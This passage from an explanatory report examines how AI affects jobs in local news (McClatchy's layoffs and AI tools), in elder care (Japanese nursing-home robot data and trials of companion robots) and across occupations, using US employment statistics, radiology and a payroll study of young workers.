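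McClatchy has given more than one account of its reasons for the layoffs. When it announced them, an executive wrote that it would invest in reporting that is "difficult to replicate". It told the union in Idaho that being unable to pay wages was not the reason for the cuts. In November, however, executives told staff that the business model behind its local journalism was no longer viable (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). They said that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17% and the number of visitors by 39% over the previous year (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*). The new plan includes four AI-driven websites, among them Crime Hunter and Camp & Country.

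These statements are compatible if McClatchy could still pay its reporters but no longer expected them to bring in enough revenue. The layoffs and the AI tool are documented, but the figures on readers come only from the company. It is also unclear how much of McClatchy's output AI writes. Mills Rodrigo cites one analysis that put the share at up to 20% on the sites of the *Miami Herald* and *The Kansas City Star*. The tool wrote four of the company's five most successful articles in April, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*.

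None of this shows that AI took over the work of the people who left. McClatchy dismissed the city hall reporters in Miami and Tacoma, and software that summarises staff articles cannot question officials or find sources, as they did. Unless a colleague takes over, nobody will cover city hall.

Replacement is more plausible at *El Nuevo Herald*, the *Miami Herald*'s Spanish-language sister paper, where McClatchy laid off all the writers. Software can translate English articles cheaply, and the Maryland audit found heavy AI use in Spanish-language news. But Mills Rodrigo does not report what will fill the paper.

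### Other newsrooms

In 2025 the *Miami Herald* hired an "AI-assisted reporter" to oversee machine-written articles about property. By July 2026 that person was reporting on property instead, an employee told Mills Rodrigo. The employee was anonymous and the company did not comment, so the reason for the change is unknown. Returning to human reporting was easy in this case because the paper already employed someone who could do it.

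Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com and PennLive, discloses that it uses AI for weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of them, which is consistent with that disclosure. The Tucson news site described earlier goes further and has a model draft its council reports. A person could still write the article in both cases, but the record doesn't show how much time the software saves.

The broadcaster TEGNA has tied job cuts much more directly to automation. It plans to eliminate the jobs of nearly 180 technical directors, who help run live programmes, and to create some jobs producing content. Editor and Publisher's *TEGNA seeks court permission for automation rollout and nearly 180 job cuts* reports that a court order in a merger dispute is blocking the plan, and that TEGNA has asked a judge to change the order. The planned cuts are in production, so they are not evidence about writing.

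### What unions have obtained

Many American newsroom contracts require an employer to give notice, usually 30 days, before it introduces new technology. Several unions at McClatchy papers filed grievances, or formal complaints of a broken contract, because the company had introduced the AI tool without warning. Staff at *The Sacramento Bee* learned of the tool when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's article.

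If the two sides can't settle a grievance, an outside arbitrator commonly decides it. But a notice clause does not forbid the technology, so a union that wins may get time to negotiate, but the company can still go ahead afterward.

Reporters also refused to let McClatchy put their names on AI-written articles. Managers in many of its newsrooms agreed and used editors' names instead, with a note about AI. AI still wrote the text, but the person who signed off on it had not done the original reporting. Columbia Journalism Review reported that some of the company's AI-written lists got details slightly wrong, which helps explain why reporters did not want to answer for them.

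### Separating the causes of job cuts

Newspapers were losing jobs long before they could use AI to write. Their print advertising collapsed, and a few technology companies took most of the online advertising that followed. More recently, search engines and chatbots have begun to answer readers' questions directly. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Who makes the choice | What to look for |
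|---|---|---|
| AI does the newsroom's writing | The publisher | Cuts among people whose tasks the software does, with as many articles as before |
| Advertising falls | Advertisers | Cuts at papers with and without AI, and fewer articles |
| Search and chat products answer readers | Readers and technology companies | Fewer visits, especially to articles that a short answer can replace |

McClatchy's loss of city hall reporters fits the second and third patterns better than the first. The company's fall in visitors is consistent with the third, but readers may also have left because they disliked the articles or found news elsewhere. AI could still have contributed to the layoffs if the company moved money from reporters to its new sites.

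An example with invented numbers shows how the third cause works. A local news site gets two million visits a month and earns two cents from each, or $480,000 a year. That pays six reporters $80,000 each. Then a chatbot starts using the site's articles to answer questions such as when a road will reopen, so readers get what they wanted without visiting the site. If visits fall by 39%, the site loses about $187,000 a year, more than it pays two reporters.

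Nobody at the site decided to use AI, and a ban on AI in the newsroom would not bring the readers back. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists this loss of direct contact with readers among the risks of chatbots. The chatbot has taken over the job of telling people the news, but it still depends on someone to find out when the road will reopen. As the site lays off reporters, the chatbot has less local news to draw on. The chatbot's owner could pay the site for its articles, but may see little reason to if other sources can answer most questions.

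Researchers could find out how much each cause matters by comparing newspapers that lost similar numbers of visitors but differ in how much AI they use. If the newspapers that use more AI cut more jobs, that would suggest AI in the newsroom contributed to the cuts, provided that the two groups were in similar financial health beforehand. Researchers cannot make this comparison with national counts of journalists, which combine all newspapers.

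### Readers' trust

Few people say they are comfortable with AI writing their news. In a survey cited in *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by people, 21% with news made by AI under human oversight, and 12% with news made by AI alone. Pew Research Center surveys cited by Russell and colleagues found that 56% of Americans would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it. Tameez (2026) notes in *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* that Jon Schleuss, president of the biggest American news union, has used this unpopularity to argue for investing in human reporters.

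Experiments partly support the surveys. In studies that Russell and colleagues review, people judged the same text less credible when it was labelled as AI-written, but the label often did not make the text less persuasive. Readers rarely recognise AI text without a label, although people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at it.

The label therefore causes most of the distrust. A publisher that discloses its use of AI loses some credibility that it might have kept by saying nothing. This may be one reason so few of the articles in the audit carried a disclosure. McClatchy's popular AI stories in April appeared under the names of real reporters, so their success doesn't show that readers accept AI.

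Not disclosing AI use is becoming riskier, however, because anyone can now check for it. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose AI models detect machine-written text about as well as Pangram does, and one of the best costs less than three cents per text. Readers who can't spot AI writing themselves may still hear about it from a rival paper or a critic who ran the test.

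## What nursing-home data and pilots show about elder care

Unlike news writing, elder care involves physically handling frail people for much of the day. Machines do little of this work, even in Japan, where the government has subsidised the development of care robots since 2013.

### Which machines do which tasks

*护工不是人*, by the Chinese technology outlet 脑极体 (2026), points out that care combines physical, emotional and cognitive work. A care worker lifts and washes people, stays patient when someone keeps asking the same question, and notices when someone may need a doctor.

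| Task | Machines | What they do without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and moving people | Powered suits that workers wear, lifting machines | Almost nothing, since a worker operates them |
| Washing and toileting | Bathing and toilet aids | Very little |
| Watching at night | Sensors in beds and rooms | Raise an alarm when someone gets up or falls |
| Reminders | Talking tabletop robots | Announce medicines and meals on a schedule |
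| Conversation and company | Robot pets, talking robots, chatbots | React to touch or speech, or hold a conversation |
| Keeping records | Tablets, monitoring devices | Log some measurements, while staff enter the rest |
| Judging someone's condition | Sensors, health checks | Report measurements for staff to interpret |

Few of these machines are AI in a strong sense. Japan officially defines a robot as a machine that senses information, makes decisions based on it and acts physically, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat connected to a heater. The robot seal Paro has a basic model of emotions and can learn to respond to its name, according to *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of companion devices. Some newer companions use language models, but most of the evidence on care robots comes from simpler machines.

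### A survey of 857 nursing homes

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. About 26% used at least one robot. Monitoring robots were the most common, at 15% of homes, followed by lifting aids at 8%. Only 3% had a bathing aid, and about four homes had a toilet aid.

Homes with robots employed an average of 48 care workers, compared with 40 in homes without them. This difference doesn't measure the robots' effect on staffing, because homes with robots were also larger and more likely to have a personnel manager. The comparison could also understate the effect if homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots.

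The economists used regional subsidies to separate cause from correlation. Many of Japan's 47 prefectures paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), but they planned to subsidise very different numbers of robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, so the differences in planned subsidies worked somewhat like a natural experiment.

Suppose that 40% of homes have robots in prefectures with generous subsidies and 20% do elsewhere, and that homes in the generous prefectures employ 5% more people. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, the extra 20 percentage points of adoption would account for the whole 5%, so adopting robots would raise a home's staffing by about 25%.

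The actual calculation also adjusts for the residents' needs, local unemployment, other subsidies and much else. "Regular" employees have open-ended contracts and usually work full time. The others have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits.

| Staff | Homes with robots compared with similar homes | Effect estimated from subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +28% |
| All nurses | +7% | +39% |
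| All employees | +6% | +26% |
| Regular care workers | +3% | −8% |
| Non-regular care workers | +8% | About double |

Chance could easily explain the 8% fall in regular care workers, but not the increases in the last column. About a third of managers reported trouble keeping staff, and robots reduced the likelihood of such trouble by an estimated 26 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 points.

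The direction of the staffing effect is easier to believe than its size. An increase of 28% would mean about 12 more care workers at a typical home, which is a lot to attribute to a few devices. The same economists found much smaller differences in their surveys from 2020 and 2022, where a home with twice as many monitoring robots had about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses, according to their research brief for the Cato Institute. This later figure is only a correlation, and it relates to having more robots rather than having any.

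In the later surveys, homes that adopted more robots, especially monitoring robots, restrained residents less often and had fewer bedsores. But robots that help residents move were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more by themselves. These are also correlations, and better management might lead a home both to buy robots and to prevent bedsores.

### Why robots can go with more staff

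A nursing home with unfilled posts can increase its staff if fewer workers leave. Suppose a home can recruit only seven care workers a year and 16% of its staff leave each year. Its staff will level off at about 44, because 16% of 44 is about seven. If monitoring robots make night shifts less stressful and the share leaving falls to 14%, staff will level off at 50, six more than before, even though the robots have taken over some tasks.

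Homes that hire extra staff need money for their wages. The Japanese government sets the fees that nursing homes charge, and the most common kind of home was 97% full, so few could earn more by raising fees or taking in more residents. Eggleston and colleagues found no effect of robots on revenue growth. Homes were therefore more likely to be able to afford extra staff if they hired them on cheaper contracts or for shorter hours.

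Headcounts can also rise without any increase in total hours worked, as when a home replaces six full-time workers with 12 half-time ones. The 2017 survey did not record hours, so Eggleston and colleagues can't tell whether residents received more human care. They suggest that monitoring robots may make part-time work easier to organise.

Workers may therefore lose secure contracts more than jobs. Experience Life's *Pumping Irony Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes* reports that homes with robots tended to hire fewer experienced full-time workers, which reduced their payroll. A flexible night shift may suit a student, but someone who wants a career in care may find fewer permanent jobs.

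Robots may also change what staff do during their hours. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that robots' share of particular tasks grew as homes adopted them, and concluded that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks. If so, robots augmented the job by taking over some of its tasks.

### Seven months in one home

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at a Japanese care home he calls Sakura and concluded that the three robots it tried increased the staff's work and the home's costs. The home had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. It tried each robot for six weeks: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a robotic seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that led exercises.

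Staff rejected the lifting robot Hug, even though it should have been the most useful. They did about 400 lifts a day and most had back pain, according to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Wright told fellow anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that care workers wanted to use their own hands. One complained that the machine moved a resident "like a piece of luggage".

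Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the robots, which took them away from residents. Wright therefore argues that the machines "displaced rather than replaced" human labour. Some residents enjoyed the robots, particularly Paro, but the manager decided not to keep any of the three.

The staff accepted other technology. They already kept records on tablets, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job the care workers disliked. This suggests that workers will readily hand over chores but resist machines taking over tasks they regard as part of caring for someone.

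### Why the survey and the observer disagree

The two accounts partly concern different machines. Most of the robots in the survey were monitoring devices, which work in the background once installed, but none of the three robots at Sakura was a monitoring device.

A survey can also count robots that nobody uses, because a manager who bought one can answer yes even if it has been in a cupboard for months. Wright interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought robots, as well as robot companies, and found substantial evidence that people largely stopped using the machines within a few months. Allison cites a 2019 study in which only about 10% of more than 9,000 care facilities had introduced any robot, and Wright thought that actual use was lower still. The 10% figure is probably lower than the survey's 26% because it covers more types of facility.

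The improvement in retention favours the more positive explanation for the extra staff. If homes needed more staff because robots added work, for example because a lifting machine took a second person to fetch and clean it, retention would be unlikely to improve.

Wright's account also has limits, because Sakura may have been unusual and six weeks may be too short for staff to become quick with a new machine. The homes in the survey had chosen to get their robots, while Sakura was only trying them out. Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by timing each task before a home gets robots and again a year later, and by recording how often staff use each machine.

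Managers and workers may also judge the same machine differently. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used such robots, only 42% said the robots reduced their psychological burden. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but the gap is a reason not to rely on managers' answers alone.

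### Trials of companion devices

Companion devices could take over some of the conversation and comfort that people provide. Researchers have tested them more rigorously than they have tested lifting machines, though mostly in small, short studies.

| Device | People | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paro, Australian care homes | 175 in the daytime measurements | Plush toy, or usual care | 10 weeks | Step counts fell more with Paro |
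| BOCCO emo, Tokyo area | 73 | No robot | 4 weeks | Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more on a scale from 20 to 80 |
| ElliQ, United States and Canada | 173 | None | At least 30 days | 80% felt less lonely with it |
| ElliQ, New York State | 107 | None | At least 30 days | "95% reduction in loneliness" |

The Australian trial is especially useful because it included a plush toy, which costs far less than a robot. The trial, summarised in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, measured the movements of people with dementia. Walking less can mean that a restless person has become calmer, but also that someone gets less exercise. A separate analysis in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* found that Paro helped people with milder dementia and less agitation more than it helped others, so those who are hardest to care for may benefit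 least.

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone to have a small talking robot or no robot. Five dropped out. Loneliness fell more in the robot group, and the plausible range for the difference was 0.4 to 5.9 points. When planning the trial, the researchers had considered a seven-point difference meaningful.

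However, the robot mostly relayed replies written by trained operators, who worked in shifts around the clock and listened to each participant's messages. The trial therefore shows that lonely people can benefit from remote human company through a machine, but not that they would benefit as much if a language model wrote the replies. A firm could now make that change cheaply.

The evidence is weaker for ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations, though it has received more publicity. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports the two results in the table. Some of the co-authors worked for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics. The robot also asked the survey questions, so users may have been reluctant to say that it had made no difference.

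The survey also left out anyone who had used ElliQ for less than 30 days, and 105 of the 278 people approached did not answer. If none of those 105 felt less lonely, the share of people who felt less lonely would fall from 80% to 50%. New York State's 95% figure for its own programme also lacks a comparison group. Some users found it annoying when ElliQ started conversations, and *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people described such robots as intrusive or patronising.

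*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports lower loneliness and depression scores among some groups of people using Hyodol, a South Korean companion robot shaped like a doll, but the changes were not statistically significant. The review also describes a two-month study of another AI care robot, in which 30 people living alone had the robot and 30 did not. Loneliness, isolation and depression all improved more in the group with the robot than in the group without it.

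*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants. It found a small reduction in depression, of 0.25 standard deviations, and no significant effect on loneliness. Only three of the trials measured loneliness, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

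*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) found a significant reduction in loneliness across 19 studies, and a larger one in institutions than in private homes. Some of the studies had no comparison group, and the people in them might have become less lonely anyway. But the effect was larger in the studies with comparison groups, so weak designs alone do not explain the result.

The type of robot may matter more, and one that can talk is not necessarily better company. In *Digital bridges to social connection*, two studies of robot pets found less loneliness, while two of conversational robots found no effect. However, one of the conversational studies involved younger people, and language models have improved greatly since then.

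### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoid robots have reached some care homes, where they mostly entertain. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), a favourable article in a state-run newspaper, describes robots at a nursing home in Shenzhen that recite poems, play Chinese chess and lead tai chi. In Japan, the operator Charm Care has been trying out a humanoid since July 2026 and is investing 300 million yen in its maker, donut robotics (APOC Wire, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model*, 2026). The source is donut robotics' own press release, which is evidence of the investment but not of any benefit to staff.

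Robots that lift people are still being tested. At a contest in a Beijing care community, a two-armed robot moved a person from a bed to a chair. It can carry up to 90 kg but is still a prototype, and its developers had previously tested it only in a laboratory, according to 北京日报's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活* (2026). In a Tokyo laboratory, Giulia De Togni watched engineers have a humanoid lift a mannequin hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. She writes in Asia Times (2026) that engineers remotely controlled some of the robots she saw, either partly or entirely.

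Robots do not always save labour, even when they lead an exercise class. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes a Pepper robot in a Japanese facility that sat slumped in a corner until someone restarted it for a class. A human handler then did the same movements beside it. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a couple who benefit from a home robot, but calls the quest for helpful, lifelike home robots "mostly a pipe dream".

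### Why homes and governments buy robots

Pay and working conditions explain why care posts stay empty more than ageing does, although ageing worsens the shortage. In 2017, Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% above the average minimum wage, and the work often injures their backs. Official projections put Japan's shortage at 570,000 care workers by 2040. *550万护理缺口，养老机器人能填补吗？* (王, 2026) puts China's current shortage at 5.5 million. It argues that sales of elder-care robots will grow rapidly only when care homes, families and whoever pays for care can calculate what a robot is worth to them.

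Subsidies affect what homes buy. In Eggleston and colleagues' data, each additional robot per home that a prefecture planned to subsidise made a home about 43 percentage points more likely to have any robots. By 2019, 43 of Japan's 47 prefectures offered subsidies. Beijing's economic development zone now supports robot makers with free testing in real facilities and money for deployment. Sales driven by such programmes are weak evidence that the machines pay for themselves.

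Immigration policy also matters, because a country that admits few foreign care workers has more reason to try machines. Japanese politicians have often presented robots as an alternative to migrants, but Japan has admitted more foreign care workers in recent years, including through a visa introduced in 2019. Vogt and Koenig note that many facilities combine several responses to the shortage. Wright suggests that robots could make it easier to employ migrants, for example by doing tasks that require fluent Japanese, and that this could lower the status of care work.

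The survey partly tests that idea. About 21% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14% of those without. The difference disappeared when Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidies to isolate the effect of robots, but their estimate was too imprecise to support or refute Wright.

Families have their own reasons to want such systems. Relatives still provide most elder care in Japan, Danely says, often for years without a break. Exhaustion can have terrible results. 脑极体 cites official figures showing that at least 486 older people died from abuse and similar treatment by family members and other carers between 2006 and 2024. Relatives who live far away may want a device that tells them a parent is safe. The robot in the Tokyo trial also read out messages that family members typed on their phones.

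### Whether a machine in an empty post displaces anyone

If a nursing home installs sensors after trying for a year to fill a night post, nobody loses a job, and the sensors watch residents whom nobody would otherwise have watched. The sensors can therefore be seen as only adding care, even though people now do a smaller share of the tasks.

Critics can reply that a post is empty only at the wage offered. If the home could have filled it by offering 1,100 yen an hour instead of 965, the sensors replaced someone who would have taken the job at the higher wage. Layoff counts would not include that person. The sensors may also reduce the pressure on the government to raise the fees that pay for wages.

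The strength of this reply depends on whether better pay was a realistic alternative. The maximum subsidy for one robot, 100,000 yen, would raise one worker's pay by 100 yen an hour for only 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Cancelling the purchase subsidies would not have funded a large, lasting raise, though a richer or more willing government could have found the money elsewhere.

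Care workers at homes with robots earned the same as those at other homes. More homes with robots said they were improving wages to keep staff (59%, compared with 45% of homes without robots). This suggests that managers used robots and better pay together, but it doesn't show what they would have paid without robots.

The argument about empty posts also weakens over time. A home that has gone without a night worker for five years may remove the post from its budget, leaving no vacancy for later applicants. To test this, researchers would have to track advertised posts as well as employees, especially in places where the shortage eases.

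### Visits, touch and conversation

Sensors are meant to replace some visits. In the Japanese government's survey of workers who had used monitoring robots, 32% said they went to residents' rooms less often. Skipping a nightly check helps a resident who was sleeping well and would only have been woken by it, but a resident who lies awake may lose the only conversation of the night.

Older people and their caregivers want somewhat different things from machines. In South Korea, older people want help preventing falls, while caregivers want help moving people, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). In a survey in Hungary cited by Eggleston and colleagues, relatives welcomed help with movement and emergency calls but were more hesitant about machines that feed or wash people. De Togni found hope and worry among families and care workers in Japan, and everyone she interviewed, including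 developers, opposed fully replacing human carers.

Defenders of companion robots can answer that many users have hardly any visitors to lose. In the ElliQ survey, 56% said the robot helped them connect with other people. The danger is greater when someone else decides how to use the time a machine saves. For example, a local authority that uses automated daily calls to detect when people living alone fall ill might stop sending anyone to visit them.

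The Tokyo trial is one of the few that measured contact with other people. Over four weeks, the robot did not measurably change how often participants saw or telephoned their friends and relatives. Only 68 people completed the trial, so it could have missed a moderate change, and families might take longer than a month to start visiting less.

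## What employment figures and employer surveys show

National statistics cover nearly all employers, so they can show whether a whole occupation is growing or shrinking. Estimating how much AI contributes to the change requires further evidence, such as comparisons between occupations or between workers of different ages.

### Five occupations over ten years

The US government estimates employment and pay in about 830 occupations every year from a survey of employers. The table compares the estimates for May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026) with those for May 2015 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2016). Trading and elder care have two rows each because no single category fits either field.

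| Occupation | Employees, 2015 | Employees, 2025 | Change | Average pay, 2015 | Average pay, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 137.9 million | 155.5 million | +13% | $48,320 | $69,770 | +44% |
| Securities and financial services sales agents | 319,280 | 489,570 | +53% | $102,860 | $109,150 | +6% |
| Brokerage clerks | 57,490 | 35,940 | −37% | $51,640 | $72,850 | +41% |
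| Radiologists | Not listed separately | 26,770 | | | $381,530 | |
| School and preschool teachers | 4,080,100 | 4,373,040 | +7% | $56,370 | $70,410 | +25% |
| Journalists | 45,790 | 39,250 | −14% | $50,970 | $102,460 | +101% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 2,189,860 | 4,305,810 | +97% | About $22,200 | $36,120 | +63% |
| Nursing assistants | 1,420,570 | 1,448,910 | +2% | $26,820 | $42,700 | +59% |

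The pay figures are not adjusted for inflation, and an occupation whose pay rose by less than 44% fell behind the average. The survey leaves out self-employed people, partners in unincorporated firms and workers whom households employ directly, so it misses freelance reporters, some radiologists and many private carers. Each edition combines three years of responses, so recent changes in staffing show up only gradually. The tables cover filled jobs but not vacancies.

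**Trading.** The number of securities agents has almost doubled since 2005, when the bureau counted 251,710 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. Over roughly the same period, most floor broker jobs at the New York Stock Exchange disappeared. The total doesn't show that loss because the category is broad, and includes people who sell financial services to the public as well as those who buy and sell securities at trading firms.

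Securities agents earned 2.1 times the average wage in 2015 and 1.6 times in 2025. If most of the new jobs were in ordinary sales, that alone could explain the drop in relative pay. Another possible explanation is that programs took over the expert part of the work, as scanners did for inventory clerks. The decline in the number of brokerage clerks, who handle the paperwork for trades, is easier to connect with automation, but ordinary record-keeping software, rather than AI, could have caused it.

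**News.** Language models could not write a usable article for most of the decade, while newspapers were losing advertising throughout. The same tables allow a rough check on the role of AI. If writing software were the main reason for the decline in journalists' jobs, other people who write for a living should have lost jobs too. The number of editors fell by 5%, but the number of writers and authors grew by 11% and the number of public relations specialists by 29%. There are now about seven public relations specialists for every journalist, up from about five. These changes are more consistent with newspapers losing revenue than with software replacing writers in general.

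Journalists' average pay doubled, but their median hourly pay rose only 65%, from $18.13 to $29.91. A few very high salaries can pull up an average. When low-paid local reporters lose their jobs, both the average and the median rise even if nobody gets a raise.

**Teaching.** School employment depends mainly on the number of children and on public budgets. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of teachers barely changed in elementary and middle schools but rose 13% in secondary schools and 20% in special education. Teachers' pay fell well below the average, which makes them harder to recruit.

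The number of teaching assistants outside universities increased by 16%, twice as fast as the number of teachers. Special education has also grown, so it is more likely that more pupils need individual support than that schools are leaving explanation to software and hiring cheaper staff to supervise.

**Elder care.** Home health and personal care aides are now the largest occupation in the United States. Their number grew somewhat less than the table indicates, because the 2015 figures left out some home-care employers that the government had recently reclassified. An ageing population needs more care, and aides' pay has risen faster than average, as expected in a shortage, but they still earn about half the average wage.

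The number of nursing assistants, who mostly work in institutions, barely grew. Their pay rose almost as fast as home aides' pay, so a lack of applicants is a more plausible explanation for the slow growth than a lack of work.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Radiology is the best-known test of a forecast about AI and jobs. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would read images better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

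Much of the expected technology has arrived. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators. They find possible tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue, measure organs, sharpen images and help draft reports. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Yet the college describes the shortage of radiologists as a "crisis".

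The official headcount seems to contradict this, but it is probably unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, so the 2025 figure is 16% lower. However, the 2023 estimate had a margin of error of about 10% either way, and the survey excludes doctors who are partners in many private practices. *Radiologists*, a careers page from Arizona State University, gives 32,450 jobs and projects growth of 5.2% between 2025 and 2035. Average pay also rose by 8% while the official count fell over those two years. If hospitals had needed fewer radiologists because of AI, pay would more likely have stagnated.

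Three explanations for the shortage are common, and they differ in how much evidence supports them.

**Reading scans is only part of the job.** This can explain why the occupation survived, but not why it became so hard to hire for. Suppose reading takes 60% of a radiologist's time. If software did all the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 60% fewer radiologist hours, even though the other tasks remained. Nothing like this has happened, because radiologists still read nearly all the scans themselves, so we can't tell from the past decade how well the other tasks protect the job.

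Demand for scans grew, judging by the number of technologists who operate scanners, which is a rough guide to the number of scans. Between 2015 and 2025, employment of X-ray, MRI and ultrasound technologists rose from about 290,000 to 364,000, or 25%, twice the growth in all jobs. If scans increased at the same rate, AI would have had to cut radiologists' time per scan by a fifth to keep the number of radiologists constant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of radiologic and MRI technologists to grow by another 5% by 2035, with about 15,300 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave.

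Licensing rules, liability and insurance payments for each scan a doctor reads all give hospitals reasons to keep radiologists. Their effect on employment is hard to measure because they apply to almost every hospital. If only some European screening programmes let software read scans without a doctor, researchers could compare how many radiologists each programme employs. These rules matter more as software improves, because while a program still misses too many tumours, a careful hospital would keep its radiologists even if the law didn't require them.

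Growing demand has the most direct evidence. Hinton was roughly right that machines would become good at reading images, but he overlooked how many more images there would be and how slowly hospitals would let software work alone. His mistake is weak evidence about the next ten years because the software is much better now and regulators have begun to let it clear some scans without a doctor.

Employment of medical transcriptionists, who type up what doctors dictate, did shrink, from 57,830 to 41,550, and their pay rose by only 17%. Speech-to-text software is a likely cause. Typing is most of a transcriptionist's job, so they had less other work to do instead.

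### How economists measure exposure to AI

Comparing five occupations leaves too many other possible causes, so economists also compare hundreds of occupations according to their exposure to AI. One common measure, by Eloundou and co-authors, starts from an official list of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require additional software. If a job has ten tasks, of which a model could speed up three by itself and four with additional software, its score is

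(3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5

Such a score estimates what a model could do. Other measures use records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic, for example, publishes the share of conversations with its model Claude that relate to each task, and classifies whether users hand the task over or work on it with the model. These records are closer to real use, but they cover one company's customers, who may not be typical of their occupations.

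Studies based on exposure can miss an effect of AI because exposure doesn't show whether a particular firm uses it. Exposed occupations also tend to be office jobs for graduates, so these studies can attribute to AI the effects of anything else that hurts those jobs.

### The payroll study of young workers

In the most influential study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

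The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were later 89 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the others. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between these two groups, since 89 is 19% less than 110, but people often misread it as a 19% fall in employment.

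Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. This is the best reason to take the result seriously, because a slump in demand for, say, software or customer service should also hurt experienced staff.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. They didn't dismiss more of them, and the share leaving their jobs fell. For example, a hypothetical firm has 100 junior employees, loses 30% of them each year, and normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 24 a year, it will have 94 juniors after one year and eventually settle at 80, without laying anyone off.

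Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how often people handed the occupation's tasks over to Claude. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about ten percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in this use. Where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work, young workers' employment showed no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. The pattern for young workers was less clear in newer data on Claude use.

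AI may replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would put beginners at a disadvantage. The payroll data offer some support for this, but the link between textbook knowledge and slower growth for young workers was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how many people in each occupation had a degree.

This applies more to brokerage clerks and junior reporters, who can start in their early twenties and work mostly with text and figures. None of it applies directly to radiologists, because they are still in training at 25.

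### Interest rates, earlier hiring and other explanations

Critics of the study's first version argued that rising interest rates could explain the gap. US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms expand less and hire fewer beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table gives the difference in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It leaves out the middle three fifths, so the results differ slightly from the headline figure. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

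| Differences taken into account | Gap, in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for how sensitive each industry is to interest rates barely changes the estimate. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

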